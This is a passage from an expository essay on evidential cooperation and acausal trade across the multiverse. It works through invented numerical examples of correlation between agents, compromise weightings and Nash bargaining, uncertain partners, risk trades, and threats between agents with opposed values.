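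If the groups are equally large and *b* is ten times *c*, like-minded agents gain from helping as long as *r*_d is more than a tenth of *r*_s. If *r*_d is a third of *r*_s, they get back about 3.3 units for each unit they give up. If *r*_d is a twentieth of *r*_s, they get back only half a unit and would do better to pursue their own values.

Halving both correlations makes no difference. As with consensus goods, neither does a larger multiverse, so the multiverse's size can't resolve DiGiovanni's objection. Buhler allows that the gains might still be fairly large with an enormous number of counterparts, even if very few had different values. But the loss from diverting like-minded agents' resources would grow just as fast.

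The same problem affects a wager proposed by Treutlein: act as if you correlate with agents who aren't your exact copies, because more is at stake if you do. A reader of Finnveden's *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations* objects that such agents might still largely share your values, in which case the wager would give you no reason to act differently.

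A negative *r*_d would make helping counterproductive, but Oesterheld thinks this is unlikely. If you believed that 0.1 per cent of agents who have considered ECL cooperate, and then learned that one randomly chosen agent does, you would raise your estimate slightly. A negative correlation would require you to lower it. The members of a large group also can't all be strongly negatively correlated with one another, because if A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same thing.

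#### A million agents

Nguyen and Aldred give the example of a million agents, of which 10,000 share your values and the other 990,000 want things that are neither good nor bad by your standards. Each agent can create $1 of value for itself or $3 of value divided evenly among all the agents. Your decision changes each like-minded agent's probability of doing the same by 0.002, and every other agent's by 0.001.

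If you keep your dollar, your values get about $21 in expectation, almost all of it from like-minded agents who also keep theirs. If you share it, your values get about $30 in expectation, almost all of it from agents with different values. Sharing is better as long as your correlation with agents who have different values is more than about a third of your correlation with like-minded agents.

The required ratio is still about a third if your values are rarer, because you have more potential partners for each like-minded agent but gain proportionally less from each partner. When one of the 990,000 shares $3, only 3 cents goes to your values, since you and your like-minded agents are 1 per cent of the population. If you were 0.1 per cent, there would be about ten times as many outsiders for each like-minded agent, but each would give your values only 0.3 cents.

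In a small population, rare values can do worse. If only 100 of the million agents shared your values, keeping your dollar would bring those values about $1.20, and sharing it would bring them about 30 cents. This is because your own dollar is certain and there are too few correlated agents to make up for giving it away. In a sufficiently large multiverse, your own dollar hardly affects the total, so the ratio of a third applies again.

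#### Partial overlap

Agents may also share some of an agent's values and not others. Finnveden considers a choice between benefiting your own values and benefiting those of a randomly chosen civilisation. Let *f* be the average overlap between your values and other civilisations', where 1 means that you care equally about both. Without ECL, a unit of benefit to a random civilisation is worth *f* to you. If *r* is your average correlation with civilisations weighted by how little their values overlap with yours, divided by your correlation weighted by how much they do, ECL raises this to

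*f* + (1 − *f*) × *r*.

| Relative correlation, *r* | No overlap | 18 per cent overlap | 50 per cent overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| 1/10 | 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.5 |

Finnveden guesses that the overlap is about 18 per cent and the relative correlation is a third. On these figures, ECL makes benefits to other civilisations about two and a half times as valuable. He feels "pretty clueless" about the correlation and suspects that after more thought he would put the multiplier between 1.5 and 10.

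His model also partly addresses Buhler's worry about unpredictable values. Everyone in it helps a random civilisation, so nobody needs to know which civilisations they correlate with or what those civilisations want. But agents must still find something that benefits a wide range of values, and if they often guess wrong, *b* falls. Suppose successful help is worth ten times what the helper gives up, but only one attempt in five succeeds. The average benefit is then only twice the sacrifice. If like-minded and differently minded agents are equally numerous, helping is worthwhile only if an agent's correlation with the differently minded is at least half as strong as with the like-minded.

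### Which values benefit

The condition is easier to meet for values that receive more help than the number of their holders would suggest. If 5 per cent of each shared $3 went to your values in the example with 10,000 like-minded agents, instead of 1 per cent, the required ratio would fall from a third to about 6 per cent. That could happen if your values were easy to guess, took few resources to serve, or were among those served by a consensus good. If an obscure tradition with equally many followers received only 0.1 per cent, its followers would have to correlate more than three times as strongly with outsiders as with one another.

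Total utilitarians do well by this standard, because strangers can easily guess what they want. But they have less to gain from trade if many civilisations already share their values. Finnveden guesses that if his own values are fairly simple, such as a version of hedonistic utilitarianism, a third of evolved civilisations with universe-wide values will share them. Those civilisations would promote his values even without trade. An agent that cares a little about happiness, but whose main aim few others share, may therefore gain more from trade than a total utilitarian does.

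If correlation falls gradually as values diverge, the best partners may be those whose values differ only moderately. Suppose that near neighbours in values can provide benefits worth twice what they give up, and correlate with an agent 80 per cent as strongly as like-minded agents do. Strangers can provide benefits worth ten times what they give up, but correlate only 10 per cent as strongly. If the two groups are the same size, each unit the agent gives up brings back 1.6 units from the neighbours and 1 from the strangers. Nguyen and Aldred describe a similar trade-off, in which close copies of a person may be strongly correlated with her but already do much of what she wants, while misaligned superintelligent AIs may have the most power to help her but might hardly correlate with her at all.

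This would favour hybrid and consensus goods that appeal to similar minds, such as those in societies of human-like beings, over specialisation between universes with different physics.

### What would settle it

Nguyen and Aldred call the size of the ratio "highly contested". Nguyen thinks the ratio is high enough to make cooperation worthwhile, because successful agents everywhere will tend to reason in similarly effective ways. These agents may also all face the same abstract choice of whether to commit to helping other value systems, even if their practical options differ. The more abstract the choice, the less an agent's values need to affect it. But agents must eventually carry out the commitment through specific actions, which may depend much more on their values and circumstances.

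Oesterheld suspects that no simple rule describes how decisions correlate. He expects that a full answer would require solving decision theory and the problem of how an agent should form beliefs about a world that contains it. Surveys could show whether people who make similar choices in games like Hofstadter's also have similar values. The results would be weaker evidence about aliens, since people share a species and much of their history.

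A rough estimate of the correlation might be enough for some trades. If *b* is a thousand times *c* and the groups are equally large, helping returns ten units for each unit given up, even when the correlation with differently minded agents is only a hundredth as strong as with like-minded ones. If *b* is only twice *c*, the correlation must be more than half as strong. So if agents with different values correlate at all, the dispute over how strongly they do matters most for modest gains, such as those from a hybrid that serves two value systems.

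## Unequal resources, uncertain partners and differing priors

Even if agents with different values correlate strongly enough to cooperate, they still have to work out, without communicating, how much each should do for the others. This was easy in the donation game because every player had the same choice and payoffs. But civilisations in separate regions would differ in their resources, in how likely others think they are to exist, and in what they believe about the multiverse.

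### Three players and six cakes

Oesterheld illustrates the difficulty with a game called superrational cake cutting. Three players who reason alike own some vanilla and strawberry cakes. Each can send any amount of cake to the others, but they can't communicate, and each must send before receiving anything. Their utility rises in proportion to the cake they eat. Player 1 likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry, player 2 likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla, and player 3 likes both equally.

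Player 1 starts with one cake of each flavour, player 2 with three vanilla cakes and player 3 with one strawberry cake. The table compares some ways to divide the cakes, with each player's utility in brackets. A cake of the flavour a player likes less is worth 1 unit to that player, and every cake is worth 1 unit to player 3.

| Division | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 1 strawberry, 1 vanilla (3) | 3 vanilla (3) | 1 strawberry (1) |
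| Oesterheld's example | 1 strawberry, 2 vanilla (5) | 1 strawberry (4) | 2 vanilla (2) |
| Better for player 1 | 3 vanilla (6) | 1 strawberry (4) | 1 strawberry, 1 vanilla (2) |
| Better for player 2 | 2 vanilla (4) | 2 strawberry (8) | 2 vanilla (2) |

All three divisions leave everyone better off than no trade, and so do infinitely many others that involve slices of cake. In Oesterheld's example, player 1 could still gain by swapping her strawberry cake for one of player 3's vanilla cakes, which would not make him worse off. No change to either of the last two rows would help one player without harming another, but players 1 and 2 prefer different rows.

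Correlation alone doesn't determine which they should choose. If player 1 sends player 2 a strawberry cake, she has some reason to expect vanilla in return. But their situations aren't symmetric, so she can't tell how much to expect.

### Why everyone should maximise the same sum

Oesterheld proposes a compromise utility function. He starts from the modest condition that if every participant likes one prospect at least as much as another, the compromise should also rank it at least as high. A theorem going back to the economist John Harsanyi implies that a compromise utility function meeting this condition must be a weighted sum of the participants' utility functions.

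The theorem doesn't require everyone to use the same weights, but Treutlein proves that they must for the outcome to be efficient when trade-offs are smooth. Agents with different weights exchange one person's utility for another's at different rates, so they could still gain from further trade.

Suppose the garden lover and the library lover again have 100 units each and square-root returns in each region, and each gives their own utility twice the weight of the other's. The garden lover then makes 80 gardens and 20 libraries, and the library lover does the reverse. Each gets a utility of √80 + √20, or about 13.4, compared with 14.1 with equal weights and 10 without trade.

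Bias reduces their gain by only about a sixth here, but it can eliminate the gain entirely when trade-offs aren't smooth. Suppose each agent has one chance to give up 10 units of utility and provide the other with 15. An agent who counts her own utility double will refuse, because she compares a loss of 20 with a gain of 15. If both refuse, each misses a net gain of 5. Oesterheld uses a similar argument for impartial weights, though he has no formal proof that every biased compromise is inefficient.

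Even if all players maximise the same weighted sum, that may not settle how to divide the cake. With weights of 2, 1 and 4 for the three players, for example, the last two rows of the table both add up to 24. Oesterheld points out that unless players' weighted utilities tie exactly, each flavour goes entirely to one player. With two flavours and three players, at least one player then gets no cake.

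### The beggar and the millionaire

One apparently fair way to choose the weights is to scale every utility function so that its worst outcome is 0 and its best is 1, then add the functions up. Oesterheld objects that some agents would do better without this compromise. If a beggar and a millionaire want different things and the compromise gives their preferences equal weight, the millionaire devotes half her resources to the beggar's wishes and gets little in return.

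For example, suppose she has $1 million, he has $10, and each person's utility before scaling is the square root of the money spent on their goals. Maximising the scaled sum splits the money equally. His utility rises from about 3 to 707, while hers falls from 1,000 to 707.

The same thing can happen to agents with equal resources. Oesterheld imagines an agent with one great wish that can rarely come true. His other preferences matter far less to him. His partner divides all outcomes into good and bad, and most decisions affect her chance of a good one. After scaling, he has only a small fraction of a unit at stake in most decisions and she has much more, so the compromise usually favours her.

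Suppose each agent faces 1,000 decisions whose effects add up. One of each agent's decisions is between granting his great wish, worth 1 unit to him, and giving her 0.3 units. Each of the other 999 is between giving him 0.01 units and giving her 0.3. Without trade, he gets 10.99 units from his own decisions and nothing from hers. If both agents maximise the sum, he gets his great wish twice and nothing else, for a total of 2 units.

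Someone who knows that a particular scaling favours her may be happy to accept it. But, as Oesterheld notes, her willingness gives her little evidence about whether the agents it harms will accept it.

Variance normalisation, which scales utilities so that they all vary equally across the possible outcomes, does not solve the problem. In Treutlein's counterexample, player 1 can sacrifice 1 unit to save player 2 from losing 3, but player 2 can do no more for player 1 than she already does by default. The two utility functions vary equally, so maximising their sum requires player 1 to make the sacrifice without getting anything in return. This is an extreme case, because no exchange could have benefited both players, but it shows that the method can't guarantee everyone a gain.

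Oesterheld suggests choosing the weights so that everyone expects the same gain from the compromise. This also requires comparing utilities, but a mistake would affect only how much each agent gains, not whether it gains. He adds that gains should probably be proportional to the resources each value system contributes. Otherwise, an agent whose values are common might gain nothing by joining, because others with the same values have already secured the benefits.

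*Commenting on MSR, Part 2* gives extra weight to values that are hard to serve, with the same aim of equal gains.

### Maximising the product of gains

Treutlein prefers to choose an outcome first and derive the weights from it. His leading candidate is the Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash. It is the outcome, among those that leave nobody worse off than the default, that maximises

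(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂) × … × (*u*ₙ − *d*ₙ),

where *u*ᵢ is agent *i*'s utility and *d*ᵢ is what it would get by default. If any agent gains nothing, the whole product is zero, so the solution gives everyone something whenever that is possible. The units of utility don't matter either. Multiplying one agent's utilities by 100 multiplies every possible product by 100, and the same outcome still comes first.

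The Nash solution is also stable in the sense that if some agents fix their payoffs and the rest renegotiate what remains, the rest arrive at the same division as before. It is the only solution that has this property, is efficient, treats the agents equally and does not depend on the units used to measure each agent's utility.

For agents who can't communicate, a rule is useful only if the others are likely to choose it too. Treutlein thinks that agents in many parts of the multiverse would discover a rule as simple as maximising the product of gains. He admits that the rule's popularity among economists on Earth may be partly due to Nash's fame and to its having come first.

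His main example is a trade between Alice, who has 10 units of resources and linear values, and Bob, the agent with √(2*x*) returns in each region, who has 5. By default, Alice has a utility of 10 and Bob about 3.16. Under the Nash solution, about 1.85 units in each region go to Bob's values and the rest to Alice's. Her utility rises to about 11.3 and his to about 3.85. Bob gains even though the resources serving his values fall from 5 units to about 3.7, because he prefers them spread over two regions.

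In the cake game, the Nash solution gives player 1 about 2.4 vanilla cakes and player 2 about 1.7 strawberry cakes, and player 3 gets the rest. Their utilities are about 4.8, 6.7 and 1.9. Player 2 gains the most units of utility, but measuring her utility on a different scale would change that number without changing how the cakes are divided.

#### Who deserves a share

Treutlein compares the Nash solution with the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each agent the same fraction of the largest gain it could get. He considers three agents with 1 unit of surplus to divide, two of whom have the same values. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives half the surplus to the shared values and half to the third agent's. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the agents' gains, so it gives two-thirds to the shared values, whose gain appears in the product twice. Treutlein finds this more reasonable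 because two agents hold those values.

But the Nash solution can reward an agent who contributes nothing. In another of his examples, three agents get 3 units each by default. Agents 1 and 2 could get 5 each by cooperating with each other. They can also do a lot for agent 3, who can do little for them. Under the Nash solution, agent 3 pursues only its own values and gets about 5.67, while agents 1 and 2 get about 4.33 each, which is less than they would get by leaving agent 3 out.

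Treutlein proves that if utilities add up across regions, there is always a division that no group would want to leave. He assumes that a group considering leaving expects the others to adopt whichever efficient compromise helps it least. In this example, one such division gives 5 units each to agents 1 and 2 and 3 to agent 3, who therefore gains nothing. This conflicts with Oesterheld's warning against excluding agents who can't repay their helpers.

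### How gains shrink when partners seem unlikely

Agents can still trade when they are uncertain who the other participants are, provided they share the same beliefs. In one of Treutlein's toy models, everyone thinks that three-quarters of agents hold one set of values and a quarter hold another. In each region, returns grow with the square root of the resources spent. By default, the common values get a utility of 0.75 and the rare values 0.25. Under the Nash solution, with each product term weighted by how common the values are, these rise to about 0.92 and 0.39, gains of about 23 per cent for the common values and 56 per cent for the rare ones.

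Trade suffers more if agents expect most others to be like themselves. They might do so because each treats its own existence as evidence that its values are common. Treutlein models this with two types of agent, each of which thinks that any other agent shares its values with probability *p*. With square-root returns, the proportional gain from trade is

√(1 − 2*p*(1 − *p*)) / *p* − 1.

With logarithmic returns and *r* units of resources in each region, it is

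[*p* log(*pr*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)*r*)] / (*p* log *r*) − 1,

as long as (1 − *p*)*r* is greater than 1. Otherwise there is no trade.

| Chance that another agent has different values | Square-root returns | Logarithmic, *r* = 100 | Logarithmic, *r* = 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 41 per cent | 70 per cent | 93 per cent |
| 25 per cent | 5.4 per cent | 17 per cent | 30 per cent |
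| 10 per cent | 0.6 per cent | 3.3 per cent | 9.4 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 0.005 per cent | none | 0.7 per cent |

With square-root returns, halving a small chance cuts the gain to about a quarter. Agents also give the other type less as the chance falls, from half their resources when it is 50 per cent to only about 1.2 per cent when it is 10 per cent. With logarithmic returns, they still give a tenth of their resources when the chance is 10 per cent, because the first few units do so much good. The percentages in the logarithmic columns depend on where utility is zero, so the rate at which they fall is more informative than their size.

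Treutlein connects the logarithmic case with Eric Drexler's idea of "Paretotopia", in which everyone cares far more about reaching a deal than about getting a larger share of it.

#### The double decrease

Armstrong, whose *Acausal Trade* series inspired the square-root model, calls this faster-than-proportional fall the double decrease. Suppose two agents can each give up *x*²/2 of their own utility to raise the other's by *x*, so each extra unit of help requires giving up more than the last. If both are certain that the other exists, each does best to provide 1 unit of help. Each then gives up half a unit and receives 1, for a net gain of half a unit.

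Now suppose each thinks the other exists with probability *q*. If they still provided 1 unit, each would pay half a unit for an expected benefit of *q*, and would lose whenever *q* was below one half. They do better to provide only *q* units, at a cost of *q*²/2. The expected benefit is *q* × *q*, so each gains

*q*² − *q*²/2 = *q*²/2.

At a probability of 10 per cent, the gain is 0.005, a hundredth of the gain under certainty, because a partner is a tenth as likely to exist and provides a tenth as much help if it does.

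An agent may be sure that her best trading partners exist, but if they think agents like her are rare, they have little reason to help her, and she can't tell them they are wrong. Suppose that in the example above she is certain that her partner exists, but her partner thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that she does. In an efficient deal with equal expected gains, she provides about 0.54 units of help, three times the 0.18 she receives. Each expects to gain about 0.037, so her partner's doubt removes most of the surplus for both of them.

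If an agent has to help each partner separately, the gains grow in proportion to the number of partners of the same kind. With hybrid goods, the gains grow faster than the number of partners, because one effort can help several at once. For the same reason, the gains also shrink faster when partners drop out.

### Deals made before knowing one's place

Agents could avoid the double decrease by following the deal they would have made before knowing which of them would exist. In the two-agent example, each agent that existed would provide a full unit of help, whether or not the other existed. Before the outcome was known, each value system's expected gain would be *q*/2, or 0.05 when *q* is 10 per cent, which falls only in proportion to *q*.

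But an agent who knows she exists may have reason to back out. She gives up half a unit and, at 10 per cent, expects only a tenth of a unit back. The deal benefits her values mainly when she doesn't exist and the other agent does. A post in Armstrong's *Acausal Trade* series compares such deals to insurance against never existing, which "always arrives too late" because anyone who can agree to buy it already knows she doesn't need it.

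Armstrong allows some exceptions. An agent might agree if she could be a simulation that someone is running before deciding whether to create her, or if a large network of other agents enforced the deal. She might also agree if the worlds without her are real and she cares about them, but then those worlds are other regions and the deal is ordinary acausal trade.

The case for an early deal is stronger when the agents already exist and don't yet know their circumstances. In Oesterheld's example of a remote-controlled cake maker, agent 1 likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and agent 2 has the opposite taste. Tomorrow they will learn which flavour the machine makes. Each can then either send himself some cake or send the other agent 20 per cent more.

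Suppose each flavour is equally likely, and each agent can send itself 1 cake. A cake is worth 2 to someone who prefers its flavour and 1 to someone who doesn't.

| Policy | If the machine makes vanilla: agent 1, agent 2 | Expected utility for each today |
|---|---|---|
| Each keeps his own cake | 1, 2 | 1.5 |
| Each sends cake to the other | 1.2, 2.4 | 1.8 |
| All the cake goes to whoever prefers the flavour | 0, 4.4 | 2.2 |

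Today both agents prefer the last policy. If the machine turns out to make vanilla, agent 1 will wish he had not agreed, so the policy works only if he would still keep to it. Oesterheld recommends committing in advance. He doubts that learning more would change the weights of a multiverse-wide compromise much, because even agents who know they are unlucky here know little about how their values fare elsewhere.

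*Commenting on MSR, Part 2* is more sceptical. It gives the example of two brothers sharing a pizza, who might have agreed, before knowing which of them would be hungrier, that the hungrier one should get more. People with different value systems may never have been equally uncertain in this way, since they usually have some idea whether their own values would benefit. If someone commits because she expects to gain, her decision is no evidence that those who expect to lose will commit too.

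### Betting on the size of the multiverse

Differences in belief can also create gains. In an invented example, Ada thinks the multiverse is 80 per cent likely to be large, and Ben thinks it is 20 per cent likely. They live in separate regions with equal resources and have different values. Ada and Ben both exist whether the multiverse is large or small, and each thinks the same amount is at stake in either case.

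If Ada and Ben each control half of their combined resources whether the multiverse is large or small, each has an expected share of 0.5. Suppose instead that both regions serve Ada's values if the multiverse is large and Ben's if it is small. Ada now expects a share of 0.8, because she thinks a large multiverse is 80 per cent likely. Ben also expects 0.8, because he thinks a small one is 80 per cent likely.

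Their expected shares add up to 1.6, although there is only one set of resources. Unlike specialisation or a hybrid good, this deal doesn't produce more of anything. One of them will end up with nothing, and the expected gain exists only because they disagree. If they discussed the evidence and both settled on 50 per cent, each would expect 0.5 again. The gain can survive discussion if they have different priors, the probabilities they assigned before seeing any evidence.

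To settle a bet like this, both agents must also be able to find out how large the multiverse is and reach the same answer without talking. Otherwise each region might serve Ada when Ben expected it to serve him, or both agents might go on serving themselves.

Bets on facts complicate the rule that everyone should maximise one sum with fixed weights. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) and *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) analyse a machine that acts for two people. An efficient policy keeps their weights constant if they share beliefs. If their beliefs differ, it evaluates each person's prospects using that person's own beliefs and shifts weight towards whoever better predicts what the machine observes.

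In the example, Ada and Ben start with equal weights. If the multiverse turns out to be large, Ada's weight becomes four times Ben's, because she gave that outcome four times the probability he did. If their values are linear in resources, she then gets all the resources. If their utilities were the square root of the resources they controlled, she would get sixteen-seventeenths. Treutlein assumes that all agents share a prior, so his models leave out this source of gain. He notes that his analysis might fail without that assumption.

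Agents with the same beliefs could make a similar deal if they disagreed about the stakes. Suppose Ada and Ben both think a large multiverse is 50 per cent likely, but Ada thinks 1,000 times as much is at stake in a large multiverse as in a small one, while Ben thinks the stakes are the same. They could agree that Ben gets all the influence if the multiverse is small and a tenth if it is large. Compared with an equal split, Ben's expected share rises from 0.5 to 0.55, and Ada's expected value rises by about 80 per cent. Ada gains because she gives up influence where she thinks little is at stake, and a total utilitarian might do well from such deals for the same reason.

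### Trading risk

Agents who agree about the odds and the stakes may still differ in how they feel about risk. Suppose the garden lover's utility is the square root of the total number of gardens, and her region has an even chance of producing 100 units of resources or none. The library lover values libraries linearly and has a region that is certain to produce 100 units. A unit makes one garden or one library in either region.

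On her own, she has an expected utility of 5, the same as 25 certain gardens would give her. The library lover values her risky region as much as 50 certain libraries. If he makes 36 gardens in his region and she turns whatever her region produces into libraries, her utility rises to 6. He gets 64 certain libraries in his region and an expected 50 in hers, for an expected total of 114 instead of 100.

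They could agree on any number of gardens between 25 and 50, and the Nash solution gives her about 37. Neither needs to know what happened in the other's region, which makes this deal easier to carry out than a bet on the size of the multiverse. But if a trillion gardens exist anyway, her utility is nearly linear, so she would give up almost nothing for certainty.

A large number of correlated agents can also reduce the need for such trades. A comment on *ECL potential objections and FAQ* points out that when an agent's choice is evidence about many similar choices elsewhere, independent risks tend to average out. If a million garden lovers each had an even chance of getting 100 units or nothing, their total would usually be within about 0.1 per cent of 50 million, so someone who cared about that total would have little risk to insure against.

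The comment adds that correlated agents may share risks and mistakes that don't average out. Suppose one unknown fact of physics determines whether the garden lover's and library lover's regions produce 50 units each or 150 each, with equal chances. By default, the garden lover's expected utility is about 9.66, the same as from 93 guaranteed gardens. The library lover could guarantee her 96 gardens and use the rest for libraries, which would give him 4 in the bad case and 204 in the good one. She would be slightly better off, and he would expect 104 libraries instead of 100.

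## Opposed values and threats

In most of the trades discussed so far, the worst a distant agent could do was produce nothing its partner wanted. But if the partner dislikes suffering wherever it occurs, the agent can also make the outcome worse for her by causing more suffering.

Armstrong says a utility function has a negative side if distant agents can reduce its value. A total utilitarian's utility function has one, because suffering anywhere subtracts from her total. Armstrong calls two utility functions opposed if each agent would rather a trading partner produced nothing than a mix of what the two agents want. At least one function must then have a negative side, since otherwise the mix couldn't harm either agent.

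Someone who wants green objects and someone who wants blue ones compete for resources, but they aren't opposed, because a region full of blue objects is no worse for the first than an empty one. An agent who wants more green objects is opposed to one who wants fewer. People who want humans to flourish are opposed to anyone who wants humans to suffer. They may even be opposed to people with a different idea of flourishing, if that idea looks like suffering to them.

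### Paying for restraint

Armstrong points out that agents with opposed values may be able to offer each other only restraint, meaning that each avoids making what the other dislikes. If one cares only about having more green and the other only about having less, even restraint can't benefit both, because each green object the first gives up is as much a loss to her as a gain to the other. They can trade only if they also care about something else.

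In an invented example, a green-lover can build 100 houses in her region. She values each green house at 10 and each grey house at 9, wherever they are. A green-hater in another region loses 5 for every green house anywhere and doesn't mind grey ones. She has 100 units of resources and can turn each into either a grey house or a library, which is worth 3 to her.

| Outcome | Green-lover | Green-hater |
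|---|---|---|
| No trade: 100 green houses, 100 libraries | 1,000 | −200 |
| Trade: 120 grey houses, 80 libraries | 1,080 | 240 |

Restraint works here because the green-lover has a good substitute for what she gives up. The green-hater gains 440 from the trade but still ends up with less than the 300 she would have had if the other region had been empty. So she can gain from trading with the green-lover and still wish the green-lover didn't exist. But if the green-lover had been planning to build grey houses anyway, the green-hater would have given up 20 libraries for nothing.

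Opposed agents can also restrain each other. Treutlein mentions moral advocacy, where a group that campaigns for its own values gets evidence that groups elsewhere are campaigning for theirs. If these efforts cancel out, all the groups would do better to spend their resources on something else. *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* suggests that cooperators avoid harming each other's values when they would gain comparatively little by it.

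In ECL, restraint toward opponents is worthwhile only if they are likely to show restraint too. Suppose two equally large groups each have a project that adds 10 units of value by their own standards and removes 15 by the other group's. If both groups stop, each is 5 units better off. But an agent should stop only if her correlation with her opponents is more than two-thirds as strong as her correlation with her own side. If DiGiovanni is right about how closely correlation follows values, many such truces would fail.

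### Losing without being threatened

An agent can lose from other agents' cooperation even if nobody intends to harm her. In one of Treutlein's examples, three agents have default utilities of 5, 5 and 15. The third gets 15 because she benefits from the other two agents' separate projects. If those two switch to a goal they share, they get 8 each and she drops to 5.

A wider deal could give the three agents 6, 6 and 17, which is better for everyone than the default. But the first two have no reason to accept 6 when they can get 8 without the third. In this example, no deal can give everyone at least the default and also keep the first two from leaving.

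Careless cooperation can have a similar effect. Suppose a popular project gives nine value systems 1 unit each and takes 2 units from a tenth. The total rises by 7, so the project looks good for the compromise. If everyone keeps choosing projects like this, the tenth value system loses every time. *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* warns that some value systems could suffer expected harm overall if cooperators accept any project that is positive on balance.

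### Why only some values can be threatened from afar

*Factors of extortion scenarios* gives an example of a threat. Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money and cost her $500, and she threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000. If he pays, he keeps $9,000 instead of nothing, but without the threat he would have kept $10,000. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill (2025), uses this loss to distinguish threats from trades. The victim of a threat is likely to think the other party's presence made the world worse, whether or not he gives in.

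An agent in another region can carry out a threat only by changing its own region. The threat therefore works only if the victim cares about that region and it can get worse by her values. A local altruist cares only about her own region, so she is safe from distant threats but also can't gain from acausal trade.

Agents who make no widgets by default also can't extort anything from a widget-lover. If they refuse to make any, she is only left where she would have been without trade. She can still get a bad deal, as Armstrong notes.

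If a distant region would have made 50 widgets anyway, someone there could threaten to stop making them. Forethought is less worried about threats to withhold or destroy good things than about threats to cause harm, because threatening harm can usually give more leverage for the same sacrifice. The widget-lover could lose at most those 50 widgets, whereas someone who cares about suffering could lose far more.

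To compare different values, suppose a distant region has 100 units of resources, and each unit can produce one widget, one unit of happiness or one unit of suffering. By default, the region produces 10 units of happiness, 5 of suffering and no widgets, and uses the rest for things that no agent in the table cares about.

| Agent | Value by default | Most it could gain | Most it could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
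| Widget-lover | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Total utilitarian | 5 | 95 | 105 |
| Suffering reducer | −5 | 5 | 95 |

The suffering reducer is a downside-focused agent, one who cares mainly about preventing bad outcomes. Once the region contains no suffering, nothing that happens there can benefit her further, but almost all its resources could be used to create suffering. The total utilitarian could lose even more, but she also has a great deal to gain.

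### Bargaining under threat

As Treutlein notes, an offer can be a trade or a threat depending on what would have happened otherwise. If the green-lover would have built green houses because she likes them, she is trading when she asks for something in return for building grey ones. If she prefers grey houses and would build green ones only to put pressure on the green-hater, she is making a threat. The green-hater can't observe or question her, so he may not be able to tell a trade from a threat.

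Threats can leave an agent worse off than the no-trade default. In a two-player game that Treutlein analyses, each player gets 3 by default, and the Nash bargaining solution would give them 4 each. Suppose the second player commits to a policy that, if they fail to agree, leaves him with 2 and the first player with −3. The Nash solution then gives the first player 2.5 and the second 4.75, because it measures gains from that worse starting point. The first player accepts because 2.5 is better than −3, although it is less than her default of 3.

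Correlated decision-making doesn't rule this out. Treutlein proves that this outcome can be the best available to each player if they hold certain beliefs about how their choices are linked. He still doubts that it is the right model for ECL, because it requires an agent to commit to doing something it would rather not do, and he thinks rational agents should refuse to give in to coercion. Threats also seem less relevant when nobody can issue one explicitly. But nobody bargains explicitly in ECL either, and he thinks bargaining theory may still apply, so threats might matter too.

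### How much threats could destroy

In its 2026 work on moral public goods, Forethought points out that a group that can pool resources to fund something all its members want may also be easier to threaten with something they all dislike. Forethought doesn't expect this to leave the threatened parties worse off overall by their own values. It makes an exception for downside-focused agents, who bear the risk but get less of the benefit.

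Moorhouse and MacAskill are more worried in their 2025 paper. They think that, on many moral views, most of the value of the future could be lost if even a small share of resources goes to carrying out threats. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a summary of the paper, MacAskill writes that the future could "even end up worse than nothing". He sets aside s-risks, the risks of suffering on a vast scale, when he expresses optimism about moral trade, and calls this "a big caveat".

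A calculation in Forethought's notes to the paper helps explain the difference. Suppose people use 1 per cent of all resources to carry out the worst possible threats. If bad things count as much as good ones, a future that would have been worth 100 is worth 99 − 1, or 98. If bad things count 100 times as much, it is worth 99 − 100, or −1.

Whether trade is worthwhile also depends on what would have happened without it. If the future would have been worth only 10 without trade and would have contained nothing bad, trade would still benefit anyone who gives bad things less than 89 times the weight of good ones. The two discussions are therefore compatible if most people give bad things a weight below a threshold like this and people with downside-focused values give them a weight above it. Neither includes an estimate of how often agents would carry out threats, and Moorhouse and MacAskill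 say they haven't looked into the subject in depth. They add that researchers are reluctant to publish on it because learning about threats can make them more likely.

Bad things could outweigh good ones even for someone who gives bad things no extra moral weight. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that some bad things may take far fewer resources to create than the good things needed to make up for them. If one unit of resources can produce 100 units of suffering but one of happiness, a classical utilitarian is in the same position as someone who gives bad things 100 times as much weight as good ones.

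Satiable values are much less vulnerable if they subtract bad things from good ones before applying their limit. If the limit is 100, a future with 10,000 units of good and 1,000 of bad is still worth 100. The same future would be worth −900 if the limit applied only to the good things.

Even threats that nobody carries out can harm their targets. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that people with the best values may be less willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of their resources to people without such scruples.

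### Whether cooperators can discourage threats

Once Bob has refused to pay, Alice gains nothing by pressing the button and loses $500. If she always carries out her threats, making one is worthwhile only if she thinks the chance that he will pay is more than one in three. If she knows he never pays, she has no reason to threaten him. But if she wrongly expects him to pay, she will make the threat and carry it out, and he will lose everything.

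Potential victims therefore benefit if they are known to refuse to give in to threats. Cooperators could also exclude agents who make threats. A reader commenting on *acausal normalcy*, an essay about norms among agents without causal contact, says that ECL does this automatically, because people who try to exploit cooperation drop out of the set of partners. Making threats also gives an agent evidence that others who reason like her make them too, which is a reason to stop if her own values include outcomes she wants to prevent.

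These deterrents don't work on everyone. An agent whose decisions aren't correlated with the cooperators' decisions learns nothing about them from its own threats. Exclusion matters only to an agent that wants something the cooperators can withhold. They can withhold widgets but not consensium. A policy of refusal deters a distant threatener only if the threatener can predict it.

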